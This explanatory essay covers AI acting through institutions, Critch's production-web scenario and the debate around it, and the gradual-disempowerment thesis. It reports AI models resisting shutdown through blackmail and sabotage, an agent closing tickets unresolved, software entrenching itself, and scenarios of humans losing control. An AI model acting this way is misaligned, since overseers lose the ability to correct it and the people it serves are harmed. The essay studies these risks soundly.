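# How AI systems could pursue goals through markets, firms and governments

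## What it means for an AI system to act through an institution

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now work inside many institutions, where they recommend purchases, assign shifts, draft advice for officials and trade on exchanges. A system in such a position can have large effects, mostly through the people and rules around it. Some researchers think this could lead to large-scale harm or a loss of human control over AI.

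Two firms might both use AI to buy packaging. In the first, the software has access to the firm's bank account, picks a supplier and pays. In the second, the software only ranks the suppliers, then a buyer approves the top one and a clerk sends the money. If the buyer always follows the ranking, the same supplier gets the same money in both firms, even though the second firm's software never makes a payment. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists, makes the same distinction between AI that makes purchases and AI that recommends them. Recommendations alone can change prices. In one model the survey cites, an AI adviser slants its recommendations to push a monopolist's price down.

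An institution is a lasting arrangement of rules and roles that coordinates many people, such as a market, a firm or a government agency. Economists differ over whether the institution is the rules or the settled pattern of behavior that results from them. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) builds on the work of the economist Masahiko Aoki, who tried to keep both views. Both matter here because software can change a written rule, such as a credit limit, and can also change what people in a market expect each other to do.

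An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards an objective, using tools such as email, payments or software. Delegation means giving a system authority to decide, whether or not a person later reviews its decisions. Steering, as the ranking software in the second firm does, means changing what an institution does by changing its prices, orders, information or rules, without taking the final action oneself.

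Alignment is the degree to which an AI system or an institution does what the people it should serve want. It often fails because the system pursues a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as sales volume used in place of good service. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to resolve support tickets quickly and closes them without resolving them.

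### Who holds the goal

When software inside an institution brings about a bad result, one can ask whose objective the result served. There are three kinds of case.

When a goal is AI-held, the AI system has its own objective and uses the institution to pursue it. Suppose training has left the packaging software with a tendency to protect its own position. The software gives its highest rankings to suppliers whose ordering systems work only with it, and after two years the firm cannot replace the software.

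An AI system has an institution-held goal when it pursues an objective that its institution already has, such as profit or savings. For example, an insurer might set an AI system to cut payouts. The system could then pick out customers who tend to give up after a first refusal and draft refusal letters for claims staff to send them.

Sometimes many AI systems interact and produce an outcome that no person or system had as a goal. Suppose forty firms run copies of the same purchasing software. Every copy treats one late shipment as a sign of scarcity and doubles its order, which empties the suppliers' warehouses.

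Saying that an AI has its "own" objective is a claim about its behavior and doesn't imply that it has feelings. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed testing whether an observer can predict what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) applies this test to both companies and machines.

The right remedy depends on who holds the goal. If the software has its own objective, engineers can retrain or withdraw it, and the firm that ran it is partly a victim. The insurer would be just as keen to cut payouts without its software, so the remedy there has to target the managers, or the law and competition they respond to. With the forty firms, an investigator who examines each copy alone may find nothing wrong. The remedy is to change the rules that govern how the copies interact, for instance by capping order size.

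Blame is harder to assign. On List's account, people are responsible for what an AI system does only to the extent that they knowingly operated it, authorized it as owners or regulators, or designed it. If everyone in those positions took proper care and the system still did harm, there is a "responsibility gap", meaning that nobody is fully answerable for something a person would have been answerable for doing. Companies produced such gaps long before AI. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987 and almost two hundred people died, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the loss. List would hold the company itself responsible, and tentatively extends the idea to AI systems capable of moral reasoning. For other autonomous systems in high-stakes settings, he wants an arrangement that transfers liability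 to someone else.

We often cannot tell these cases apart, although all of this assumes that we can. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, found limited though growing evidence that AI agents pursue anything like self-interest. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that an AI agent has no inherent values, and that it comes into conflict with its users because nobody can write down an objective completely. From outside, a badly written objective and an AI-held goal can look the same. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, uses the term "adversarial delegation" for a pattern in which an agent recommends more expensive products to richer users, even against their explicit request. The definition does not assume that the agent has intentions. The pattern could come from a developer's commercial aims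 or from habits in the training text, and we cannot tell which by measuring the prices.

### Four levers

An AI system can act through an institution most directly by spending money. It needs access to an account, a spending limit and sellers who accept its orders. People open the account and set the limit, and for most goods people still make and deliver what it buys. Hadfield and Koh point out that when an AI's purchases differ from what its users want, the users get the wrong goods and prices may stop reflecting what people want. Prices will still reflect what people want if each buyer is small relative to the market and the errors are independent and average zero. If software has a general bias towards one marketplace, the errors are not independent.

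An AI system needs a place in the chain of command to have authority over staff. The firm has to tell its workers to take tasks or ratings from the software, and let the results affect their pay or their jobs. Workers still perform the tasks and can refuse them, at the risk of losing pay or their jobs. Danzig (2022) argues in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, drawing on the history of bureaucracies and markets, that day-to-day control of people depends less on force than on rewards and punishments. If that is right, a system that allocates shifts and bonuses already has the ordinary means of control.

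Supplying information is the way of acting through an institution that requires the least access. The system needs no account or rank, only decision-makers who rely on what it tells them. A person still makes the decision, but this is a useful safeguard only if that person can check the advice. A buyer who has ten minutes and a single ranking can do little more than approve it. People lower in an institution can also influence decisions this way, by shaping what the AI reads. In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) consider Chinese officials whose superiors might assess them from AI-written reports. Such officials can direct their underlings to write the documents that the AI will read. The AI's report would then influence the superiors' decision, but it would serve the junior official's objective.

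An AI system has legal standing if the law recognizes it as a party that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Hadfield and Koh describe two routes. In the first, a registered person or company is responsible for the actions of each AI agent that enters a transaction. This keeps a human involved, though few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control. The second gives the agent legal personhood, as the law did for corporations, along with assets that a court could seize. Legislators or judges would have to take that step, and transactions could then take place without a human responsible for them. The question is starting to matter in practice because AI agents have begun to run shops.

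The remaining human steps can shrink for ordinary reasons. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which yes-or-no decisions pass along a chain, and each participant may correct an error or add one. The best order depends on each participant's chance of correcting an existing error divided by its chance of introducing a new one, and the participant with the highest ratio should go last. At the end of 2025 they thought this probably still put people last, but not inevitably. In a fact-checking experiment they cite, letting the AI decide alone whenever it was confident enough came close to the best possible result. A firm that acts on such findings removes people from its decisions for the sake of accuracy, without any AI pursuing a goal of its own. Writers on gradual disempowerment worry about the combined effect of such choices. They use the term for the step-by-step loss of human influence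 over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them.

### The principal-agent problem when the agent is software

A homeowner who hires a builder cannot watch all the work and may not know good work from bad. Economists call the homeowner the principal and the builder the agent. The principal-agent problem is that an agent with other interests, or other information, may not do what the principal would have chosen. Jensen and Meckling gave the standard account of the problem's costs in 1976, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies it to AI. In their account, the principal spends money on monitoring, and the agent spends money on "bonding", which means giving assurances such as a guarantee. The value that is still lost is called the residual loss.

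The problem can arise without bad motives. LaCroix points out that an agent who shares the principal's aims can still do the wrong thing if the two know different things, while with equal information the principal could in theory write a contract that gets even a selfish agent to act as the principal wants. The problem comes from actions the principal cannot see and abilities the principal cannot judge beforehand. Sometimes it also arises because both parties know what happened but neither can prove it to a court.

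Kolt applies the analysis to software using an instruction borrowed from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which platform the agent may use, which customers it may approach or by what means. The law would require a human agent to interpret such an instruction reasonably and sometimes to ask for clarification. The usual remedies for agency problems are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but a bonus or the threat of dismissal has no obvious effect on a program. Kolt doubts that any of the three will work well on agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and which operate at great speed and scale.

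A supervisor who can read a hundred orders a day cannot review every order from an agent that places ten thousand. The supervisor must slow the agent down, check only a sample or rely on another program, and each option has a drawback. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats the agent's permissions as adjustable: broader permissions lower monitoring costs, because the principal reviews less, but raise the residual loss, because more can go wrong.

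Copies of one program with the same inputs make the same mistakes, so their errors don't cancel as independent errors can. If five hundred clerks misjudge prices independently, and none tends to guess too high or too low, the error in their average estimate is typically about 22 times smaller (the square root of 500) than one clerk's error. With five hundred copies of one program, the average is as wrong as a single copy's estimate. Hadfield and Koh expect such correlated mistakes both within firms and between them.

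Software eases some parts of the problem. It does not dislike work, and Hadfield and Koh suggest that designers could shape its rewards so that it does not shirk. Its overseers might also be able to read its internal states, which no employer can do with a clerk. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues, however, that an agent may store what it knows in forms nobody can reliably interpret, and that monitoring is costly in any case. These are good reasons to expect hidden information to persist, but they don't show that software is worse than people in this respect.

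Loyalty is the harder problem. For-profit companies build the most advanced agents, and Kolt observes that an agent with no self-interest may still fail to serve its user, for instance by using the user's confidential data for other purposes. The packaging firm's software may then be pursuing an institution-held goal that belongs to its developer rather than to the firm.

### Institutions as artificial intelligences, and AI as an institution

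Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, counts markets and bureaucracies as artificial intelligences that people invented long before computers. Each takes in a narrow kind of input (prices for markets, entries on forms for bureaucracies) and finds patterns in more information than any one person could handle. Machine learning does the same with digital data. The three differ in how they get information: bureaucracies require people to provide it, markets give people incentives to provide it, and machine learning systems gather what they can find.

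On this view the most pressing question is how markets and bureaucracies will use machine intelligence, which puts the goals held by institutions first. Danzig also argues that software that changes with experience should be supervised the way organizations supervise junior officials, with probation, regular audits and wider powers only after a good record, rather than tested once and certified like a bridge or an engine. Writing in January 2022, he assumed that machines only find correlations and have no grasp of causes, which fits poorly with agents that form plans and carry them out. His advice on supervision does not depend on that assumption, and it applies with more force to such agents.

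Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and agents, learn statistical patterns from enormous bodies of human text. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) groups them with print, markets and bureaucracies, as means by which people use what other people know. A model's output, like a price, is a "lossy" summary that leaves out most of the detail. Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making, and would rather ask what a summary omits and who gains from the omission. Their example is the grain trade of nineteenth-century Chicago. Standard grades let buyers trade without inspecting each load, but they also let the owners of grain elevators mix good grain into poor until the blend just reached a higher-priced grade, which left farmers feeling cheated but struggling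 to explain how.

If Farrell and colleagues are right, the cases that matter are those in which an institution or no one holds the goal, rather than those in which an AI system does. The evidence is mixed. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which one Anthropic model tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down, and an OpenAI model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. The models may have been replaying stories from their training text, but a firm whose email such a model controlled would face the same blackmail either way. Settling the question would require knowing whether a model's apparent goals stay the same from one situation to the next, and Hadfield and Koh cite research on both sides. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that future systems may be more like agents.

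Scholars also disagree about whether an institution can hold a goal. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of their book *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit set three conditions for agency. An agent must have states that represent how things are, states that specify how it requires things to be, and the capacity to intervene when the two differ. List thinks that firms and states qualify, because social scientists cannot explain what they do without ascribing aims to them, but that the pedestrians on a street do not. Farrell and Shalizi, by contrast, deny that either bureaucracies or markets have intentions. A group's view can also differ from its members' views. Suppose three directors will sign with a supplier only if it is both cheap and reliable. The first thinks it is both, the second thinks it is only cheap, and the third thinks it is only reliable.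 A board that votes on each point separately will sign, because a majority finds the supplier cheap and a majority finds it reliable, although two of the three directors think it fails the test. The reviewer objects that individuals still choose the voting procedure, which limits how far the group has a mind of its own. An AI adviser could exploit this procedure. If its report persuades the second director that the supplier is not cheap, the board will reject the supplier, even though no director has changed their mind about whether it passes the test.

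## The production web: automated firms that trade mainly with each other

A company's board can lose control even if no adviser misleads it, because it may keep handing decisions to software to keep up with competitors. The AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote a story about this possibility in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum. "Multipolar" refers to a world with several powerful actors instead of one. In the story, humanity dies out without any single person, company or AI system causing it. Critch calls the network of automated companies that causes the disaster the "production web".

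### How the story goes

Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies turn it into "management assistants". These programs read a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff and even settle conflicts between workers. At this stage, people still do the work and the software only directs it. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes up to the chief executive.

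The most automated firms negotiate fastest, and they begin to trade mostly with each other. Critch puts the early ones in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, alongside a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Together these firms can operate without input from companies outside the web. One of them then develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years most firms in the web have replaced all their workers with software and robots, and have given the workers very generous retirement packages.

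The boards are still human, and in the comments under the post, Critch described how they lose control. At first the directors meet regularly with the automated chief executive and correct its course. Then they notice that these meetings slow the company down, and they tell the chief executive to act without them more and more often, even if it warns them that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards never reach an agreement. Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle, presumably because a pact between competitors to slow down could look like a cartel.

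People enjoy plenty of cheap goods. The automated companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail to audit. The low prices also make it hard to bring a legal case against them, because antitrust policy relies on a consumer welfare standard, under which a case depends mainly on harm to consumers, such as higher prices.

By the time people agree that the companies' objectives threaten them, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut down their well-defended facilities. Because the companies no longer need to keep people happy, less and less of what the companies do benefits anyone. Eventually they use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Jan Kulveit and co-authors have since made a related argument about society as a whole, including culture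 and the state.

### An outcome that does not depend on who does what

Critch tells the story several times with different details, but every version ends in human extinction. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep the companies as customers, and regulators demand detailed reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries must either follow or decline. In a much faster version, programs that negotiate deals in a new digital currency are doing business with almost every major company by day 150.

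Critch calls what the versions have in common a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. The post's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if someone gets distracted, the rest keep walking and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front choose the route, but it hardly matters who they are. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's plans than to divert that friend alone.

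In a military example, two countries each threaten total retaliation if their detection systems report an attack, and one system malfunctions. Catastrophe follows whether the system launches the weapons itself or sends a false report to officers who have orders to launch them.

In the production web, firms that automate slowly lose business to firms that automate quickly, so the economy ends up automated even if many firms hold out. Aligning or shutting down one AI system would achieve little, because another would take over its role. Critch proposes to complement the alignment of individual systems by changing the conditions under which firms interact, which means easing the pressure to produce and finding more cooperative ways for firms to deal with each other. The post treats both approaches as arguably necessary.

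The versions illustrate robustness but cannot demonstrate it, because Critch wrote the same ending for each. Whether real economies behave this way depends on how much and how quickly slow firms lose out to competitors. One commenter, who has every researcher they mentor study the post, thought Critch assumed too much efficiency. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against firms that automate.

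In Critch's story, no one holds the goal of "maximizing production". The phrase only loosely describes what each company does, and nobody set out to have the economy as a whole pursue it. *TASRA* (2023), a later taxonomy of large-scale AI risks, similarly sorts them by whose actions lead to the harm, whether those actors are unified and whether they act deliberately. It includes harm from the unanticipated interaction of many AI systems. But Critch also describes the companies' true objectives as "large and opaque networks of parameters" that developers tuned for productive business practices. This makes it sound as if the software has its own objectives, and much of the criticism starts with that implication.

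### Two forerunners

Critch credits the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander with the term "ascended economy", for a network of companies that runs without people and gradually comes to disregard their values. Alexander explained the idea in 2016 in *Ascended Economy?*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, using the example of a company that makes car batteries. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother uses a car with one of its batteries to drive her child to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with machines, and each replacement is profitable. Then an automated investment fund buys the company, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated firms, in an economy that still grows but no longer serves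 anybody.

Alexander saw a difficulty with this, because every company should trace back to some human want. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones to those companies, and so on. Investors should trace back to people in the same way. The AI agents that have begun to run real shops fit this pattern, since they sell to people. A closed loop could still form by accident, for example between a firm that turns steel into mining robots and a firm that uses mining robots to produce steel. Or there could be a hundred layers of firms between a mine and its final customers, each serving the one below it slightly wrongly, so that the last does something far from what the customers want. Alexander did not expect the future to look like this, and thought it more likely that a superintelligent AI would emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build such an economy.

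Three years later, *What failure looks like* (2019), by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who became Critch's main critic, described a slow loss of control in two parts. In the first part, AI makes it much easier to pursue whatever people can measure. People build proxies for what they want and patch them as they fail, until the patching becomes too complicated for human judgment. In the second part, training produces some systems that seek influence, because such systems have good reason to perform well in training. They make themselves useful while institutions could still recover if the systems failed. Eventually, military leaders may give an order and find that it isn't carried out.

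Christiano's world looks much like Critch's, with widespread automation, rising wealth and regulators who cannot keep up. Unlike Critch, Christiano traces the problem in both parts of his account to AI systems that fail to do what their owners want.

### Why would an aligned firm stop serving its owners?

Christiano argued in the comments that the production web's systems must be misaligned too. A company that served its shareholders would also automate, join the network and produce at close to maximum efficiency. Competition explains why companies produce and save so much, but not where the proceeds go. He asked how a company would come to aim at production if every machine in it aimed to benefit the shareholders, and why the shareholders would end up with nothing.

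Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. The companies are imperfectly aligned, and those that use their resources only to acquire more tend to outcompete those with other aims, such as good relationships between people and their children. Each company's board approves each small loss of alignment.

The engineer Eric Drexler challenged the starting point, arguing that companies today mostly try to maximize the value of their shares, which is different from benefiting their shareholders. A company can raise its share price by polluting the place where its shareholders live, trapping its customers, some of whom hold its shares, or ruining a competitor whose shares the same people own. So even a perfectly obedient automated company might start out with the wrong objective. This does not fully answer Christiano, though, because the company that harms Drexler's shareholders still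 pays them, while shareholders in the production web eventually cannot get anything out of companies that they legally own.

Christiano also asked at which particular decision an aligned chief executive would stop serving people. One possible answer is that aligned executives had handed over to misaligned ones, in which case the story is about misalignment after all. Another is that the aligned executives would have lost to competitors if they had served people. In that case, Christiano asked why they could not gather the same resources as their competitors and let the shareholders decide how to use those resources.

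Critch's account contains no such decision. The board orders the speed-up, the chief executive obeys, and the faster company makes more trade-offs that the board would have rejected. Christiano considered this a standard example of misalignment. Alignment research tries to prevent systems that keep their owners content with each decision while drifting away from what they want, as well as systems that behave well only when someone can check.

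### The missing warning

An aligned AI chief executive that saw disaster coming should tell the board, even if its rivals were causing the problem, because it would want human help to avoid an outcome that is bad for everyone. Christiano added that in the story the machines still get their factories and electricity while people run short of food and water. Systems that worked for people would put as much effort into securing food as into securing factories and electricity.

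Critch replied that by this point the board has told the chief executive to move so fast that the two rarely talk. This explains why warnings become less frequent, but a single meeting is enough to warn of extinction. The story therefore works only if the system does not foresee extinction or the people who hear the warning cannot act on it.

The researcher Carl Shulman doubted both. He argued that AI advisers that did not lie to their own side would tell the leaders of the major powers that they were about to die. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined output of more than $40 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. Governments this powerful regulate companies for much less serious reasons, and there are few enough of them to strike a bargain. They have also avoided nuclear war with each other. Another commenter suggested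 that leaders might trust AI systems that are good at most things but bad at handling conflict. Shulman thought systems powerful enough to run a war were unlikely to be so bad at predicting one.

Critch estimated a 10% or greater chance this century of this kind of race, in which two or more cultures give up control of their technology until people die out. He put the chance of a world takeover by a single actor at about 3%. Both are personal estimates that do not follow from the story. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but thought they probably would not.

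### What it costs to keep human values

Christiano argued that looking after people would barely slow an automated economy. Suppose that investors on average save 99% of their income, while one investor saves 95% and spends more on human needs. By his estimate, this investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the investor's wealth would multiply by 10,000 to the power of 0.95/0.99, or about 6,900, so the share would fall by only about 31%. Either way, the investor would be thousands of times richer than at the start. Christiano added that taxes usually move far more than this from high savers to low savers.

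Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he worried about the early stages. In his example, two cultures both want to preserve human values. A group that cares only about efficient business emerges in the first culture, and its automated companies make that culture more productive. The change is too gradual to alarm leaders on either side. By the time the first culture threatens the second, the first culture's leaders have little power over the group, and the second culture lets a similar group grow to keep up.

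Christiano asked why people who care only about power would do better than people who care about human flourishing and also invest for the future. Critch answered that the easiest way to gain influence is often to copy the efficient group or invest in it. Christiano pointed out that this assumes the group is already ahead.

Critch also thought that the production-minded parts of different cultures might cooperate with each other better than the cultures themselves do. Christiano tested this with a hypothetical example of widget makers in the United States and China. An American firm that gives its methods away to Chinese firms does worse than one that charges for them, so competition should eliminate that kind of cooperation. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. Companies that served their shareholders could also make that deal, so nothing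 in the exchange shows why indifference to people would be an advantage in bargaining.

### Could aligned AIs solve the bargaining problem?

Critch sees the basic failure as one of bargaining, because every board would prefer a slower race but none can bring it about alone. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argued more generally in a lecture that intelligent systems with aligned values can still end up in "game-theoretic tragedies". In the cartoon that opens his slides, one self-driving car asks a second car whether the second car's passenger would take control and pull over if tailgated, then uses the answer as a threat. Both cars could be serving their own passengers faithfully. Christiano accepted that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining.

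Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thought alignment might make the bargaining problem manageable. If people had AI systems that reliably did what they asked, they could ask those systems to design cooperative successors. The systems would also have a reason to become cooperative themselves if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same. Kosoy called for more research but found it plausible that solving alignment for one AI and one user would largely solve cooperation too.

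*Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, offers a more recent argument against part of this. Developers usually train AI as if the world were a fixed source of feedback, but the world changes in response to a system once it is deployed, and the past becomes a poorer guide. The paper concludes that an extremely capable problem-solver built this way is unlikely to be cooperative. If so, Kosoy was too hopeful in expecting systems to become cooperative for their own reasons. The suggestion that they could design a cooperative system on request is harder to dismiss, because designing one is itself a problem that a capable problem-solver could work on. However, companies would need to make the request before competition had led them to deploy something else.

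### Do small errors multiply?

Critch used arithmetic to defend the idea that alignment comes in degrees. Calling a system aligned because it does 99.99% of what people want is like rounding 0.9999 up to 1, and the difference grows with repeated multiplication. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself 10,000 times gives about 0.37, and doing so a million times gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is practically zero, while 1 stays at 1.

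The comment does not specify what each multiplication represents. It could be a decision or a handover from one AI system to the next, with 99.99% of the remaining alignment kept each time. Either way, the calculation assumes that all the errors push in the same direction and that nobody corrects any of them.

If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, they would mostly cancel. A million errors of 0.0001 each would typically add up to about 0.1 (0.0001 times the square root of a million), which is a noticeable drift but not a total loss. Critch has a reasonable case that they would not cancel, because competition would tend to preserve errors that speed up production. Those errors help a company grow, while errors that slow production lose it business.

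Correction makes a bigger difference. Suppose each decision keeps 99.99% of the company's remaining alignment, and each board meeting restores all that was lost since the previous one. The table shows alignment just before each meeting, when it is lowest.

| Decisions between meetings | Lowest level of alignment |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 |

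A company whose board meets every hundred decisions can make a million decisions without falling below 0.99, because only the number of decisions between corrections matters. This fits Critch's story rather well, because the boards in it get into trouble by giving up their check-ins. The arithmetic therefore supports the story only if competition really does force boards to give them up.

Markets correct errors too. A firm that delivers the wrong steel loses the order, even if many layers of other firms separate it from a human customer. At Critch's rate of error, Alexander's hundred layers would keep about 99% of what people wanted. Each layer would have to lose about 0.7% for half of it to be lost. But customers only correct what they notice and pay for. They would return faulty batteries, but might never learn that the battery maker had drained an aquifer.

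It is also generous to assume that a meeting restores everything. One commenter suspected that Critch and Christiano had different kinds of check-in in mind. If a small team can check and correct a system in a couple of days, then a company that skips check-ins is saving time on a system that was only slightly misaligned to begin with. If a check takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better. Christiano's 2019 account suggests that checks get harder as systems improve, until people need other AI systems to do the checking.

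### Where the exchange ended

Rohin Shah, who summarized the debate for a newsletter on alignment research, concluded that the story needs both an alignment failure and a coordination failure, and that fixing either one, or making it much less severe, would make the story implausible. Critch agreed. Nobody in the exchange showed how companies that fully served their owners could produce this ending. Critch came to describe the web as misaligned with human culture overall, though each part is aligned well enough that the people who deal with it let it keep running.

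The argument therefore depends heavily on how well aligned a system has to be before people let it run. Critch expects companies to deploy systems once they are reliable enough to give their own stakeholders an advantage, which may fall well short of what human survival requires. Christiano largely shares this worry, since he expects many people to be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that please the board and pass the best available audits. But they disagreed about what to do. Christiano thinks the most direct remedy is to make systems easier to align, because people would then have less reason to accept bad ones. Critch expects companies to work hard on alignment anyway and would have additional researchers work on bargaining, on the premise that coordination is difficult enough to erode human control first. Neither had measured how difficult it is, and they left open how alignment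 affects the timing of deployment, partly because companies keep their plans and standards confidential.

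## Gradual disempowerment: institutions that no longer need people

In Critch's story, companies stop serving people once they can run without them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues, January 2025) makes a broader case that covers the whole economy, the state and culture. It argues that economies and governments have served people fairly well mainly because they needed people to function, and that AI could remove this dependence step by step. A version of the paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025 as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

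The argument has six claims:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, broadly give people what they want, but nothing about them guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They influence them deliberately, for example by voting, and the systems also rely on human work and thought.
3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
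4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other, so trouble in one can spread. A company can turn money into political influence and then use that influence to make more money.
6. If the systems drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

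The first two claims describe the present, and the sixth is a prediction that needs much more support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that handing decisions to AI is not the same as permanent disempowerment, because people may still be able to overrule the system, replace it or change the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why each of these options would disappear.

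### Explicit control and implicit alignment

Explicit control is deliberate human influence over an institution, such as voting, regulation, boycotts or strikes. Implicit alignment is an institution's tendency to serve human interests because it needs people to work, pay, comply or fight. The paper's example of implicit alignment is a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it without anyone having to vote for it, because they want to earn a living, and customers can pay for it because they earn a living too.

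The paper supports this picture with two figures for the United States. Consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and labor's share of GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. So people do much of the producing, mostly for other people.

The figures do not show that consumers' spending depends on their work. Consumers also spend dividends, pensions and government benefits, so in principle they could go on buying 70% of output without earning any wages. The authors accept that this is possible but think it would take redistribution on an unprecedented scale.

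They consider implicit alignment the more important of the two, and easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. The claim is hard to test for the same reason. The best available evidence comes from countries where the government needs its citizens less than most governments do.

### How the economy could come to need people less

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved on to others. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over that judgment too, which would leave fewer kinds of work for people to move into.

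"Gradual Disempowerment" gives several reasons why firms would adopt AI. Firms that insist on close human oversight would lose business to firms that don't, as in the production web. An expert takes years to train, while a company can copy software for the cost of the computers that run it. Employers also face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes when they hire people, but few equivalent costs when they use AI. Expectations can also speed up adoption. If students expect AI to do most accounting within ten years, fewer of them will train as accountants, which will give firms more reason to automate.

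People would lose explicit control along the way. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so it would have less force if AI could do their work. A company with a bad reputation may struggle to recruit staff today, but it could use AI workers without that difficulty. Software would also make more of the decisions about suppliers and investments, so fewer of them would reflect what a person wanted.

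### Taxes, soldiers and laws

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive to citizens because they needed their money, labor and military service. Governments had a reason to pay for schools when they needed skilled workers, and to extend political rights when they needed motivated soldiers. Even tax collection depends on most people paying without being forced.

AI could weaken this reliance in three areas, the first of which is tax. If AI companies provided most of a government's revenue, the government would lose less money when its citizens were poorly educated, unhealthy or uncooperative.

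Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue. Citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. The comparison only partly supports the argument, because an oil state needs less tax from its citizens but still needs people as soldiers, police and officials. AI could remove several of these kinds of dependence at once, which has no precedent. The outcome also depends on a country's earlier history. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and still is one.

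The second area is security. Even totalitarian governments have so far needed people to run their security services. A government cannot treat its soldiers and police, or their families and hometowns, too badly, because the soldiers and police might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance might let a government break up protests before they grew.

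In the third area, law, people currently write the rules, interpret them and decide how strictly to apply them. Politicians might start asking AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing ones mean. They would still vote on laws, but the law could become so complicated that citizens would need AI to find out what their rights are.

Governments could do all this for respectable reasons. AI administration would probably be faster and cheaper, and software does not take bribes. A country that does not adopt it may also fall behind its rivals.

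### Ideas that spread without people

"Gradual Disempowerment" makes a similar argument about culture, in which it includes beliefs and customs as well as art and media. Beliefs have always needed people to hold them and pass them on. A belief that ruins a community usually declines with it, which limits how much harm a widespread belief can do. If AI systems write, select and repeat much of what circulates, a belief could survive even while it harmed the people who held it.

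Their early example is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did most of the spreading.

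### Why the systems might not correct each other

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that action by voters and governments would be enough if the economy stopped serving people, because influence between the economy and other social systems can do harm as well as good. Governments regulate companies, for example, but tobacco companies also spent decades using their profits to influence laws and public attitudes.

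Fixing a problem in one system can also create one in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This replaces lost wages, but citizens now depend on the government for their living, while the government no longer depends on their taxes. It could threaten to cut their payments, and they would have little to withhold in return. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI content has to decide which content is acceptable, which gives it more power over what they believe.

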